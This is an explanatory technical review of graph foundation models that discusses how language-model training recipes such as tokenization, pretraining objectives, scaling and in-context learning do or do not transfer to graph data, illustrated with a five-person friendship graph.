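# Graph foundation models: do the training recipes of large language models transfer to graph data, and what could go wrong?

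## What is a graph foundation model, and which parts of the language-model recipe does it copy?

A graph foundation model (GFM) is a machine-learning model pretrained once on many graphs so that it can be reused on graphs and tasks outside its training. A graph here is a set of things joined by relations, such as people joined by friendships, atoms by chemical bonds, or bank accounts by payments. The idea comes from large language models (LLMs), which are trained once on a huge body of text and can then translate, summarise or answer questions with little or no further training. In graph learning, researchers have mostly trained a new model for each dataset and task.

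The evidence on whether the LLM recipe transfers to graphs differs from one part of the recipe to the next. Successful transfer would also bring a risk, because a model trained on many graphs learns which structures are common in them and may favour those structures in a graph where they do not belong.

### A graph of five people

Ana, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another. Cleo is also friends with Dev, and Dev with Eli. The five people are the *nodes* of a graph, and the five friendships are its *edges*. The data attached to a node are its *features*. In this example, each node has one feature, weekly hours of exercise, which is 8 for Ana, 6 for Ben and Cleo, 1 for Dev and 0 for Eli. The *degree* of a node is its number of edges, so Cleo has degree 3, Eli has degree 1 and the others have degree 2.

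Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo belong to a gym while Dev and Eli do not. Four of the five friendships join two members or two non-members, and only the one between Cleo and Dev joins a member to a non-member. *Homophily* is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or trait, and a common measure of it is the share of edges that join matching nodes, here 0.8. A *motif* is a small pattern that can be counted inside a larger graph. This graph contains one triangle (Ana, Ben, Cleo) and one three-pointed star, with Cleo at the centre. Motif counts vary a good deal between kinds of graph. Friendship networks tend to be rich in triangles, because friends of friends often become friends, whereas rings of three atoms are uncommon in molecules.

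Prediction tasks on graphs concern nodes, edges or whole graphs. *Node property prediction* fills in unknown labels of nodes. For example, a model could infer Eli's hidden gym membership from the hours of exercise, the friendships and the other four people's memberships. *Link prediction* determines whether an edge exists between two nodes, such as whether Ben and Dev are friends even though the record doesn't list the friendship. A *graph-level task* predicts a single property of the whole graph, such as whether the group of five friends will still exist in a year or whether a molecule is toxic.

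### One step of message passing

The standard tool for all three levels is the graph neural network (GNN), which updates each node's representation from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. This update is called message passing. For example, suppose each person's new value is half their old value plus half the average of their friends' old values. Cleo's friends have 8, 6 and 1, which average 5, and her own value is 6, so her new value is 5.5. Dev's friends have 6 and 0, which average 3, and his own value is 1, so his new value is 2. The same rule gives Ana 7, Ben 6.5 and Eli 0.5.

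In the second round, Eli's value becomes half of 0.5 plus half of Dev's 2, or 1.25. Of that 1.25, 0.75 comes from Cleo, who is two steps from Eli. After *k* rounds, a node's value depends on every node within *k* steps of it.

A real GNN keeps a list of numbers for each node where the example has one, and it learns the mixing rule from data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Foundation Models*, give the general form, which in words is:

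new state of *v* = U(old state of *v*, M(old states of *v* and its neighbours, features of the connecting edges))

M gathers the messages and U combines them with the node's current state. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, highlights two properties of this construction: the order of the neighbours does not matter, and every node uses the same M and U. Because of the second property, a trained GNN can in principle run on a graph of any size and shape.

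In practice people train a new GNN each time. Sato (2026) points out in *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* that a given set of GNN weights works only for one task and a fixed number of features with fixed meanings. A network fitted to the five friends takes one number per node, the hours of exercise, so a table of atomic properties would be useless to it. Zhou, Li and Chen (2026) write in *Graph Foundation Models*, a tutorial for database researchers, that practitioners often have to redesign the model, collect new labels and retrain from scratch when the domain, the features or the target change.

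The averaging in the example also assumes that connected nodes tend to be alike. One round shrank the gap between Cleo and Dev from 5 to 3.5, although they differ on the label of interest. This smoothing removes noise when friends are mostly alike, but it blurs the distinction the model has to draw when edges mostly join unlike nodes. So even an ordinary GNN's design can favour one kind of structure before the model sees any training data.

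### The recipe in five parts

LLM training relies on a shared vocabulary, a large and varied corpus, one self-supervised objective, predictable gains from scale, and adaptation to new tasks with little extra training. For each of these, we need to ask whether it carries over to graphs.

A language model's vocabulary comes from a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into words or pieces of words from a fixed list and gives each a number. *Invariant-Based Weight Sharing for Message Passing* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, whose tokenizer turns the word "than" into 621. The number is the same whether the word appears in a cookbook or a contract. Graph datasets have no such list. A node may be an atom in one dataset and a user in another. Sato gives the example that the first feature might record whether a paper contains the word "language" in a citation network,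 but whether an atom is carbon in a chemical dataset. This leaves open whether any unit means the same thing in both.

LLMs are trained on text of nearly every kind, much of it from the open web. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (Bechler-Speicher, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta, reports that varied, high-quality public graph data on the scale of billions of nodes are still missing. The team also doubts that molecules and social networks share much transferable structure. It is therefore an open question whether enough graph data exist, and whether a model would learn more from a mixture of them than from a single kind.

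A typical LLM is pretrained on a single task, predicting the next token from the text so far. This training is "self-supervised", meaning that the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label anything. Most later uses fit the same task, since a translation or a summary can be written as a continuation of the text, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in a survey of GFMs. The five friends, however, have no order, so there is no next one to predict. Liu and colleagues also observe that graph tasks are fewer than language tasks but less alike in format. The output may be a label for a node, a yes or no for a pair of nodes, or a single value for a whole graph. It is unclear which single prediction task would prepare a model for all of them.

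Scale matters because it improves language models predictably. A model's error falls roughly as a power of its size, error(*N*) ∝ *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of parameters and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would make about a fifth less error, and a developer could estimate this before training it. In 2025, Wang and colleagues listed established scaling laws among the things GFMs lacked. A year later, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues reported such curves for a model trained on industrial graph data, but their evidence comes from one large graph and doesn't show whether the curves hold across many different graphs.

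Finally, an LLM can be adapted to a new task with little data. A user can fine-tune it, which means training it further on task data, or use in-context learning, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Designers of graph models have to decide what a prompt should contain when a new graph has features and labels that the model wasn't trained on.

Acacia, which Sato released in September 2026, copies this recipe almost literally. It is a GPT-style transformer with 315 million parameters, trained from scratch on 11 billion tokens, without any pretrained language model. The corpus is the link structure of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Pages are nodes, hyperlinks are edges, and each page's web domain is its label. Sato cuts out neighbourhoods of 8 to 128 pages and writes each one as a sequence, with one token per node, edge or label. A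 header token before each of these gives its type and the node it belongs to. Pretraining is next-token prediction. In half of the cases the model predicts the labels from the nodes and edges; in the rest it predicts edges, nodes or some combination. Because a graph has no natural reading order, Sato shuffles the tokens within the given part and within the part to predict.

Unlike a language model, Acacia has no fixed vocabulary. Each node gets a new random identifier for every input, and Sato scrambles the words of each page into 64 numbers so that no single number has a meaning of its own. The model can then rely only on how nodes and features relate to each other within the graph it is given. To adapt it to a new graph, a user adds a few labelled example graphs to the same input, without connecting them to the new one. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects, Acacia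 identified the right subject 54% of the time with one or two examples per subject, compared with 14% for guessing. On PubMed, which has three classes, it scored 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

These comparisons use weak baselines, chance and an untrained copy of the network, but they establish that in-context learning can come from graph data alone. In 2023, Liu and colleagues listed in-context learning only as an ability they hoped to see in GFMs, with a handful of studies on it.

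### Already here, or not well defined?

Liu and colleagues first posted their survey in October 2023 and present it as the first to define graph foundation models. They define a GFM as a model "expected to benefit from the pre-training of broad graph data" and adaptable to a wide range of graph tasks. The word "expected" makes this a description of an aim. A few months later, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2024) made a bolder claim in the title of their paper, *Position: Graph Foundation Models Are Already Here*.

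The body of that paper claims less than its title. Mao and colleagues sort existing models by how widely they transfer. ULTRA handles one task, knowledge graph completion, across datasets from many domains. DiG handles many tasks within one domain, chemistry. OFA covers citation networks, molecules and knowledge graphs, but its users must first turn all node features into text, and its developers trained it jointly on all of those kinds of data, which may limit how well it transfers to new ones. The paper concedes that no existing model transfers across all graph tasks and all domains. *GFT*, which introduced a model the same year, opens with nearly the same observation but reaches the opposite conclusion, that GFMs with the desired performance across varied tasks do not yet exist. Bahi attributes much of the disagreement to different standards for what counts as a GFM, which seems right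 because the two sides hardly disagree about what any given model can do.

A more serious objection is that graphs, unlike text, are not one kind of data. Eremeev, Bazhenov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* that graphs are "not actually a single domain" but a way of representing data from many. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*. Spotting a fraudster in a social network and judging whether an accident is likely on a stretch of road are both node property prediction, but they have almost nothing else in common. They conclude that the term "graph foundation model" is not well defined by itself and ask researchers to say which graphs and tasks a model is for.

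Bechler-Speicher and colleagues formalise the view that LLMs and image transformers are already foundation models for graphs, each specialised in a single shape of graph. In this view, text is a chain in which each token is a node with an edge to the next token. An image is a grid of patches, and a table is a set of nodes with no edges.

The reply is mathematically correct, but it is a weak reason for optimism because the shape of text never varies. In a chain, every node except the two ends has exactly two neighbours, and there are no triangles or stars. Degree and motifs differ greatly between a friendship network and a molecule, but they carry no information in text, where everything lies in the tokens and their order. Each token in a GPT-style transformer can also draw on every earlier one, not just its neighbour in the chain, and extra numbers attached to the tokens encode their positions.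 The success of LLMs therefore shows that the recipe works when the structure is fixed in advance, but graphs are difficult because their structure is not fixed. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues themselves warn that designs fitted to chains and grids can do badly on other graphs. This difference also affects the risk of bias, because shapes can be common or rare in a collection of graphs, whereas in text only the tokens can.

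The definition affects which models count. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (2026), a benchmark, includes only models that are pretrained with self-supervision on unlabelled graphs from several domains and then adapted using a few examples. That excludes models whose pretraining needs labels. Platonov and colleagues include a wider range of models, among them G2T-FM, the system of Eremeev and colleagues, which takes a model that others pretrained on tables and gives it graph statistics, such as each node's degree, as additional columns. G2T-FM hardly qualifies under the 2023 definition, since its backbone was not trained on graph data, unless one counts a table as a graph without edges. For most purposes it is enough to define a GFM as a model pretrained on graph data and meant for reuse on graphs, and often tasks, outside its training, and to explain borderline cases briefly.

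Nobody seriously disputes that graph foundation models (GFMs) can work when they are limited to one kind of graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as Paris, *capital of*, France, and ULTRA can fill in missing facts in knowledge graphs whose entities and relations were absent from its training. It can do this because it describes each relation by how it interacts with other relations, and these patterns are comparable across knowledge graphs. Pretrained chemical models carry over to new molecules because all molecules are made from the same set of elements. Platonov and colleagues also list a model for road networks only. After more than fifty GFM papers in two years, Zhou and colleagues think single-domain models are the more realistic goal for now, because pretraining on mismatched domains can make results worse. As Bahi explains, developers of the models that work either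 found or constructed something that stays the same across all the graphs in scope, but nobody knows of anything that serves this purpose for all graphs.

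## What can stand in for a shared vocabulary of words?

*GraphLand* (Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova, 2024), a benchmark of 14 industrial graphs, includes a graph of shop products and a graph of roads. In hm-categories, the nodes are 46,500 products of the fashion company H&M, and an edge joins two products that the same customers often buy. Each product has 35 features, and the task is to predict which of 21 categories it belongs to. In city-roads-M, the nodes are 57,100 road segments in a large city, and an edge leads from one segment to the next if traffic rules allow the move. Each segment has 26 features, and the task is to predict a number, the average speed of travel.

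A GNN's weights are set up for a fixed number of input features, so a network trained on the products cannot take a road segment's 26 features. Padding these with nine zeros would make the network run, but the weight trained on a product's third feature would then multiply a road's third feature, which measures something else. The output doesn't fit either, because the network produces 21 category scores and the road task requires a speed.

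A language model has neither problem, because its inputs and outputs use the same tokens. Researchers have proposed substitutes for such a vocabulary, which differ mainly in how much of the original features they keep and whether a given input number means the same thing across graphs.

### Describing nodes in words

The most direct substitute is language. *One for All* (OFA; Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed template to describe every node and edge in a short text. The text for an atom gives its element, atomic number and other chemical properties, and the text for a paper gives its title and abstract. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length, and a GNN takes the embeddings as its input features. The GNN's first layer therefore always receives the right number of inputs, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers.

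The same method works for labels. *One for All* adds a node for each class, whose text describes the class, and connects these class nodes to the node being classified through a "prompt node" that describes the task. The GNN then scores each class node. Adding a new class requires only a description, so the model can try to assign nodes to it without any labelled examples.

This approach depends on how well the language model interprets the descriptions, which is a serious restriction for data such as the road segments. A segment could be described as "length: 312; lanes: 2", but nothing in the method ensures that the embedding of 312 is closer to that of 310 than to that of 3,000. Platonov and colleagues judge that current LLMs cannot effectively process the varied numerical and categorical features of real-world graphs. (A categorical feature takes one of several values with no natural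 order, such as a colour.) Bazhenov and colleagues explain that this weakness attracted little attention because the popular benchmarks consist largely of citation networks and other graphs whose features come from text. A model could therefore do well on them without solving the problem of differing features.

### Making the features the same length

Graphs without text need some other route to a common format. Many systems compress each dataset's features to a fixed number of columns, usually with singular value decomposition (SVD). *FoundAna* (2026), which introduces a model for detecting anomalous nodes, gives the procedure. Let X be the table of features, with one row per node and one column per feature. SVD factors it as

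X = UΣVᵀ

where each column of V is a weighted combination of the original features, and the combinations are ranked by how much of the data they account for. Keeping the first *d* of them, V_d, and computing XV_d gives every node *d* numbers, whether it started with 35 or 26. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting each feature's average.

*AnyGraph* (Xia and Huang, 2024) applies SVD to both the features and the adjacency matrix, which records which nodes share an edge. It pads short results with zeros, reverses the order of the feature components, and adds the two sets of numbers together, so that the strongest feature components are added to the weakest structural ones. AnyGraph then sends the result to whichever of several small "expert" networks best distinguishes the graph's existing edges from pairs of nodes with no edge. GCOPE, the system in *All in One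 and One for All* (2024), also reduces features to a common length. It then adds one or more extra nodes, called coordinators, to each training dataset and links them across datasets so that training can treat separate graphs as one.

Platonov and colleagues point out that such methods match the dimensions of the features but not their meanings. If the first component roughly measures product popularity in the H&M data and road width in the city data, the model applies the same weights to both. Even two road networks may not match, because SVD leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, so wide roads may get positive values in one city and negative values in another. SVD also keeps the combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data, which may not be the ones that predict the label. For example, a rare warning flag on a bank account contributes little to that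 variation but may be the most useful feature for finding fraud.

AnyGraph's experts reduce this problem, since no single network has to fit every dataset, but AnyGraph chooses among them by edge prediction, not by what the columns mean. SVD remains in use despite these faults, probably because it takes little compute and needs no labels. FoundAna, from September 2026, for example, begins with SVD.

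*OpenGraph* (Xia, Kao and Huang, 2024) goes further and removes the features altogether. It scores the similarity of pairs of nodes by the dot product of their feature lists and adds edges between the highest-scoring pairs. The model then works only with connections. This removes the mismatch, because every graph has connections, but it also discards the feature values.

The choice of similarity score matters too. In the graph of five friends, where the only feature is weekly hours of exercise, Dev (1 hour) and Eli (0 hours) are nearly alike, but their dot product is 0. Dev's dot product with Ana, who exercises the most (8 hours), is 8, so the method would link Dev to Ana before Eli. Dot products make more sense for word counts, where a high score means that two documents share words. Xia and colleagues tested OpenGraph on datasets whose features, where they had any, were derived from text.

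OpenGraph and AnyGraph turn classes into nodes, as *One for All* does, but without descriptions. They connect each class node to the nodes known to belong to that class, then predict the missing links. This adds 21 nodes to hm-categories. The method does not work for the road data, because a speed is not a class that a segment could link to.

### Layers that ignore the order of the columns

Other models assign no fixed meaning to each column. *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once* (Finkelshtein, Ceylan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three requirements for such a model. Reordering the feature columns must leave the predictions unchanged, and reordering either the nodes or the classes must reorder the predicted scores in the same way. A model that meets these requirements cannot rely on column 3 being a price, so it must use the labelled nodes of the new graph to infer how each column helps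 with prediction.

GraphAny, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, introduced, does this with ordinary least squares. Let F be the features after some averaging over neighbours, F_L its rows for the labelled nodes, and Y_L their labels. The predictions for all nodes are

Ŷ = F F_L⁺ Y_L

where F_L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the best linear fit in one calculation without gradual training.

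In the example of the five friends, the average hours of each person's friends are 6 for Ana, 7 for Ben, 5 for Cleo, 3 for Dev and 1 for Eli. Ana, Ben and Cleo are gym members, Dev is not, and Eli's status is unknown. We add a constant column so that the line need not pass through zero. The best fit for "non-member" is then 1.6 − 0.257 × (friends' average). Eli scores 1.34 for "non-member" and −0.34 for "member", so the fit correctly predicts that Eli is not a member. If the table recorded minutes instead of hours, the coefficient would be 60 times smaller and the predictions would be the same.

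These coefficients do not transfer to other graphs. In pretraining, GraphAny instead learns how to combine five such predictions. One uses the raw features, two use features averaged over one or two steps along the edges, and two use the difference between a node and its surroundings, which helps when edges join unlike nodes. The mixing weights depend only on how far apart the five predictions are, so the number and order of the columns do not affect them. This leaves so little to learn that Zhao and colleagues could train GraphAny on 120 labelled nodes from a single dataset and apply it to 30 other graphs.

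Finkelshtein and colleagues regard this learned average as too limiting and build the symmetry into every layer of a GNN instead. In their model, TS-GNN, the same weights update every feature column using its own values at the node and its neighbours, the sum of all feature columns, and the labels. They proved that 12 learned weight matrices are enough to describe every linear layer that respects the three symmetries. They also proved that networks built from such layers can approximate any continuous function with the required symmetries on sets of nodes, apart from a small excluded set of inputs. These proofs don't establish whether training on a few graphs finds a function that works on others, which has to be tested by experiment.

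Because of this symmetry, if two cities both record speed limits, TS-GNN cannot use the shared name or position of that column and must work out its role again from labelled segments. Both models also need some labelled nodes in the new graph, which *One for All* does not. *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize Over Architecture?* (2026) also objects that both have a fixed message-passing design and that all reported TS-GNN results use at most two layers. Two segments of city-roads-M are 127 steps apart on average, so a two-layer model could not handle a task that depends on distant traffic.

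### Units learned from the graphs themselves

Graphs come without a list of words, but a model might learn one. The units in *GFT* are computation trees, which record where a node's messages come from. Eli's tree has Eli at the root, Dev below him, and Dev's two friends, Cleo and Eli again, below Dev. A GNN turns each tree into an embedding. Vector quantization then replaces the embedding with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a list of learned vectors. During pretraining, the codebook entries move towards the tree embeddings, and a penalty keeps the embeddings close to the entries. The model also has to reconstruct the trees, which forces the entries to retain useful information. Two nodes from different graphs can then share an entry, as two texts can share a word.

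Node features must still be put into a common form before the codebook can be used to compare trees, because a tree's embedding depends on the features of its nodes. The codebook's entries also come from the pretraining graphs, whereas a language's words exist before any model does. A kind of tree that is rare in those graphs may have to share an entry with more common ones, and the model would then be unable to tell them apart.

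Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature and Structure Alignment*, chose a unit that does not depend on what a feature means. Their model, ProGFM, scores each edge on each feature by how similar its two ends are:

similarity = 1 − |difference between the two nodes| / range of the feature

Hours of exercise range from 0 to 8 among the five friends, so the edge between Ben and Cleo scores 1 and the edge between Cleo and Dev scores 1 − 5/8 = 0.375. A score of 0.375 means the same for hours, prices or road widths. ProGFM sorts the scores from all pretraining graphs into a limited number of typical values and learns, for each value, how strongly a feature should pass along an edge with that value.

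This is a neat way to get a unit that carries over between datasets, but ProGFM applies it to features already compressed with SVD. Each layer also multiplies the compressed features by a learned weight matrix before computing the scores. The same weights apply to the first component of every dataset, which reintroduces the mismatch in meaning.

### Giving the graph to a language model

An ordinary language model can take graphs as input instead of a GNN. The simplest method is to write the graph as text, for instance as a list of each node's neighbours. Alternatively, a graph encoder can turn the graph into a fixed number of vectors, called graph tokens, which the language model receives alongside the words of the question. Text uses the vocabulary the model already has. Graph tokens make the input shorter, but the encoder has to learn to produce vectors that the language model can use.

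*Less is More* (Shirai, Srinivas and colleagues at IBM, 2025) compared the two using Phi-4-mini, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The training tasks were to count a graph's nodes, count a node's outgoing edges, and decide, by two different search methods, whether one node can be reached from another. Each task had 3,000 training examples with worked solutions, on graphs of 20 to 100 nodes. The tests included larger graphs of 140 to 160 nodes.

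The comparison had four arms. Two received the graph as text. One of these used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the language model's layers, and the other used P-Tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors that stay the same for every graph. The third arm received the edges only as graph tokens, and the fourth received both graph tokens and text. The table gives the share of correct answers for counting a node's outgoing edges and for reachability by depth-first search.

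| Method | Outgoing edges, familiar sizes | Outgoing edges, larger graphs | Reachability, familiar sizes | Reachability, larger graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with text | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| P-Tuning with text | 100% | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Graph tokens | 76% | 16% | 96% | 25% |
| Graph tokens and text | 99% | 87% | 98% | 85% |
| Most common answer | 15% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Graph tokens did nearly as well on familiar graph sizes, at least for reachability, but their performance collapsed on larger graphs. Shirai and colleagues trace much of the collapse to their encoder, which had a fixed number of places for nodes, and places beyond the hundredth never had an edge during training. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against graph tokens in general. Stronger evidence comes from comparing P-Tuning with the combined method, which added real graph tokens to the same text. P-Tuning's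 extra vectors contain no information about the particular graph, yet it did better on larger graphs, so in this experiment the graph tokens contributed nothing useful beyond the text and may have interfered with it.

The text-trained LoRA model also adapted better to new tasks than the graph-token model. At first, it correctly identified whether a graph has a cycle through a given node only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often kept searching after it had returned to the starting node. After 30 examples of this task, it reached 99%, while the graph-token model reached 69%.

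These results concern only graph structure. The nodes had random English words as names and no features, so the experiment does not show whether a language model can use 35 columns of product data. Size is another obstacle. The H&M graph has 10.7 million edges, and an average product has 461 neighbours, so writing out the features of one product's neighbours would take about 16,000 values. Text also imposes an order on nodes that have none, so Zhao and colleagues doubt whether language models suit graphs. Phi-4-mini is a small model, and larger ones may handle long inputs better, but they would still have to read numbers as text.

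### Numbers and categories

On industrial graphs, methods that infer each column's role from the new dataset have done better so far. Bazhenov and colleagues tested four of the systems above on hm-categories, where always naming the most common category is right 19% of the time. TS-GNN and GCOPE reached 20%, AnyGraph 15% and OpenGraph 9%, while GNNs trained on the dataset itself reached up to 69%. The scores also depend on each system's training data and treatment of labels, so they do not isolate the effect of how it handles features. They do show that a system can accept any table of numbers and still make poor use of it, and that TS-GNN's symmetry was not enough by itself to prevent this.

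If there are labels and time for training, the simplest solution is a small input module for each dataset. GraphFM, a 2025 model by Lachi and colleagues, combines such modules with a shared, pretrained network. If the module is a single table of weights and the shared network takes 64 inputs, the H&M data need 35 × 64 = 2,240 new weights and the road data 1,664. The module learns which columns matter by training on the task, and a similar module at the output can produce either category scores or a speed. Platonov and colleagues consider this approach workable with fine-tuning. But it rules out in-context learning, because the new weights need training before the model can make any predictions.

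To avoid that step, a model has to learn in pretraining how to handle unfamiliar columns. *Towards One-for-All Foundation Model for Attributed Graph Clustering* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for clustering, which means sorting nodes into groups without labels. Its model, OFAG, processes each column separately and records how a node's value changes as it is repeatedly averaged with the values of nearby nodes. Under the averaging rule used earlier for the five friends, Cleo's hours go from 6 to 5.5 to 5.33, and Dev's from 1 to 2 to 2.5. A small transformer converts each sequence into a new value, using the same weights for every column.

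OFAG was trained on artificial graphs with continuous, categorical, count and word-based features, including the types of column that text-based models handle badly. On ten real datasets, a single frozen OFAG had better average results than methods fitted to each dataset separately. But its encoder never compares two columns, so it cannot itself detect a pattern that depends on a combination of features, such as a large payment from a new account. Models pretrained on artificial tables can relate columns to one another and to known labels. Systems that adapt these models to graphs are the only ones Platonov and colleagues found to outperform well-tuned GNNs on industrial data.

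## What should the model be trained to predict?

Next-token prediction, the task behind most language models, suits text because text has an order. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model that got every factor right would capture everything that makes one text more likely than another. Completing "17 + 25 =" requires arithmetic, and completing "the capital of France is" requires knowing a fact. The other widely used objective, according to *Graph Optimization Foundation Model* (2025), is to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides, as the language model BERT does.

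The product rule also holds for graphs, whatever order the nodes are listed in, but no order is more correct than the others. The five friends from the earlier example can be listed in 120 orders. If training shuffles them, even a perfect model of the group cannot predict who comes next, and guessing the order alone adds ln 120 ≈ 4.8 to its loss. For 100 nodes, it adds about 364.

A fixed ordering rule reduces this waste. *GraphVQ* (2026) introduces a model for generating graphs and orders the nodes breadth-first. It starts from a random node, lists its neighbours, then their neighbours, and breaks ties at random. This leaves 16 of the 120 orders for the five friends. Most researchers, however, have replaced next-token prediction with tasks that need no order, and the model needs a different kind of knowledge to do well on each.

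### Hidden links

In masked link prediction, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues chose for their billion-scale model GraphBFF, the developer removes some edges from a graph, runs a GNN on the rest and trains it to recover the missing edges. A model that answered "edge" for every pair would always be right about those, so the developer also samples pairs with no edge between them. The model gives each pair a score *s*, for example the dot product of the two nodes' representations, and the function σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability *p*. For one true edge (u, v) and one false edge (a, b), the binary cross-entropy loss is

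L = −ln p(u, v) − ln(1 − p(a, b))

Suppose the hidden friendship, between Ben and Cleo, scores 1.5 and the false one, between Ana and Eli, scores −1. The probabilities are 0.82 and 0.27, so the loss is 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.51. If both probabilities were one half, the loss would be 1.39. Training raises the first score and lowers the second, mostly by making Ben's and Cleo's representations more alike and Ana's and Eli's less alike.

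If the edge between Ben and Cleo stayed in the input, message passing would mix their values and reveal the answer. *What's Behind the Mask* (2022) adds that hiding edges makes pretraining resemble later use, when the model also has to predict edges that are missing from its input.

Link prediction trains a model to learn which nodes tend to be close, so the model can ignore anything that does not affect which nodes are linked. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Graph Foundation Models* (Zhao, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the criticism that the task overemphasises local structure. Link prediction can also make a later task harder. If the hidden edge joins Cleo and Dev and the model gives it a score of −1, the loss on that edge is 1.31. Training then makes their representations more similar, even though they differ in gym membership, the label of interest.

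Akula, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict in *Same Graph Cross-Task Transfer in GNNs*. They trained three kinds of network on both the edges and the node labels of the same graph, using one task to help the other, and kept the test edges out of message passing. Learning labels first reliably improved link prediction on homophilous graphs. Learning edges first was much less dependable for label prediction and sometimes made the results worse. It helped mainly where the graph's structure made edges easy to predict and label prediction still had room to improve. Because both tasks used the same graph, differences between datasets cannot explain the failures.

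### Hidden features

*GraphMAE* (2022) hides features instead of edges. It blanks out the features of some nodes, encodes the graph with a GNN, blanks out the encodings of the same nodes, and trains a decoder to rebuild the original features from the surroundings. The loss for one node is

(1 − cos(x, x̂))^γ

where x is the true feature list, x̂ the rebuilt one, and cos their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With γ = 2, a similarity of 0.9 costs 0.01 and a similarity of 0.5 costs 0.25, or 25 times as much. With γ = 1 the ratio is only five, so a higher γ concentrates training on the nodes that the model gets badly wrong.

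This task rewards learning how a node's features depend on its surroundings, but a model can often do well by copying the features of neighbouring nodes. Among the five friends, guessing the group average of 4.2 hours of weekly exercise for everyone gives a mean squared error of 9.8. Guessing the average of each person's friends' hours instead reduces the error to 2.2. This one averaging step removes most of the error without any knowledge of triangles, stars or distances. *GraphMAE* warns of this problem where nodes have many neighbours or resemble them closely. The model also doesn't have to learn any structure that doesn't help to predict features, and a graph without features has nothing for the model to reconstruct.

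Later work has changed the information that models predict from. *ReCoG* (2026), for instance, reconstructs features in several domains at once, using contexts defined by the same comparison rules in every graph.

### Recognising a node in altered copies

Contrastive learning does not rebuild anything. A common version makes two altered copies of a graph, for example by deleting some edges and blanking out some features, and trains the model to recognise the same node in both. Bahi gives the usual loss:

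L = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) ]

Here zᵢ is a node's representation in one copy, zᵢ⁺ is its counterpart in the other, the sum runs over all the candidates, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates the candidates. Suppose Cleo's similarity to her own counterpart is 0.9, her similarities to two other people are 0.5 and 0.1, and τ is 0.5. Her counterpart's term then makes up 61% of the sum, and the loss is 0.50.

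The model learns features that distinguish nodes and stay the same under the alterations, and training encourages it to discard whatever the alterations change. If they delete edges at random, for example, a node's exact degree becomes an unreliable clue. The developer therefore has to know in advance which changes are harmless. Deleting one of the three friendships within the triangle leaves the group connected, but deleting the friendship between Cleo and Dev splits it in two.

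*CORE* (2025) argues, from theory and experiments, that rebuilding masked features and contrasting nodes are closely related, and combines them in one method. But the two behaved very differently in *GSTBench* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the most careful comparison of objectives so far, which varied only the objective and kept the networks, data and evaluation fixed. The study pretrained standard GNNs on ogbn-papers100M, a citation graph with about 100 million papers and 1.6 billion edges, cut into about 11,000 pieces. One objective was GraphMAE's, which rebuilds masked features, two were contrastive, and two predicted the graph's edges. The study then tested each model on eight other graphs, five academic or encyclopaedic and three from online shops, with five labelled nodes per class for classification.

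Pretraining with GraphMAE's objective consistently beat starting from a randomly initialised network. The other four objectives gave unstable results, sometimes worse than no pretraining, and the contrastive methods often hurt performance even on graphs similar to the training data. These failures occurred even though Song and colleagues chose the saved version of each model by its average score on the test datasets, which favours pretraining. They attribute the contrastive methods' failures to a dependence on artificial alterations of the graphs.

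The success of feature reconstruction may be harder to generalise. Every node in the experiment carried text that a language model had turned into embeddings, and Song and colleagues suggest that these rich features made the training signal stable. A road segment with 26 measurements is a less informative target. The result therefore supports feature reconstruction for text-attributed graphs, but provides little evidence about how it would work on the industrial tables of the previous section.

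### Random walks as sentences

Another approach creates the missing order with random walks. A random walk starts at a node, moves along a randomly chosen edge, and repeats. A walk from Eli must go to Dev, then continues to Cleo or returns to Eli with equal probability. The resulting list of names can be treated as a sentence. *CyberGFM* (2026) applies this to company computer networks, to detect intruders who move from machine to machine. It generates walks through the network, hides or replaces some of the nodes, and trains BERT to predict the original nodes. In one version, each walk must follow connections in the order they occurred.

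Training on walks rewards a model for learning which nodes occur near each other, including nodes several steps apart, but not directly for recognizing that two nodes in distant parts of a graph play the same role. Walks also sample nodes unevenly. A long walk on the graph of five friends visits each person in proportion to their degree, so Cleo makes up 30% of the sequence and Eli 10%.

*Toward a Graph Foundation Model* (Tang and Chen, 2025) uses walks differently. Its model, RWPT, represents each node by eight walks of four steps. For each visited node, the model receives a language-model embedding of the node's description and the node's distance from the start. The transformer's outputs are averaged over the first step of all the walks, then over the first two steps, and so on. The model learns to match each average to the right starting node, rather than to predict the next node. This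 is contrastive learning again, but the wrong answers come from other nodes' surroundings, so the method doesn't require altering the graph.

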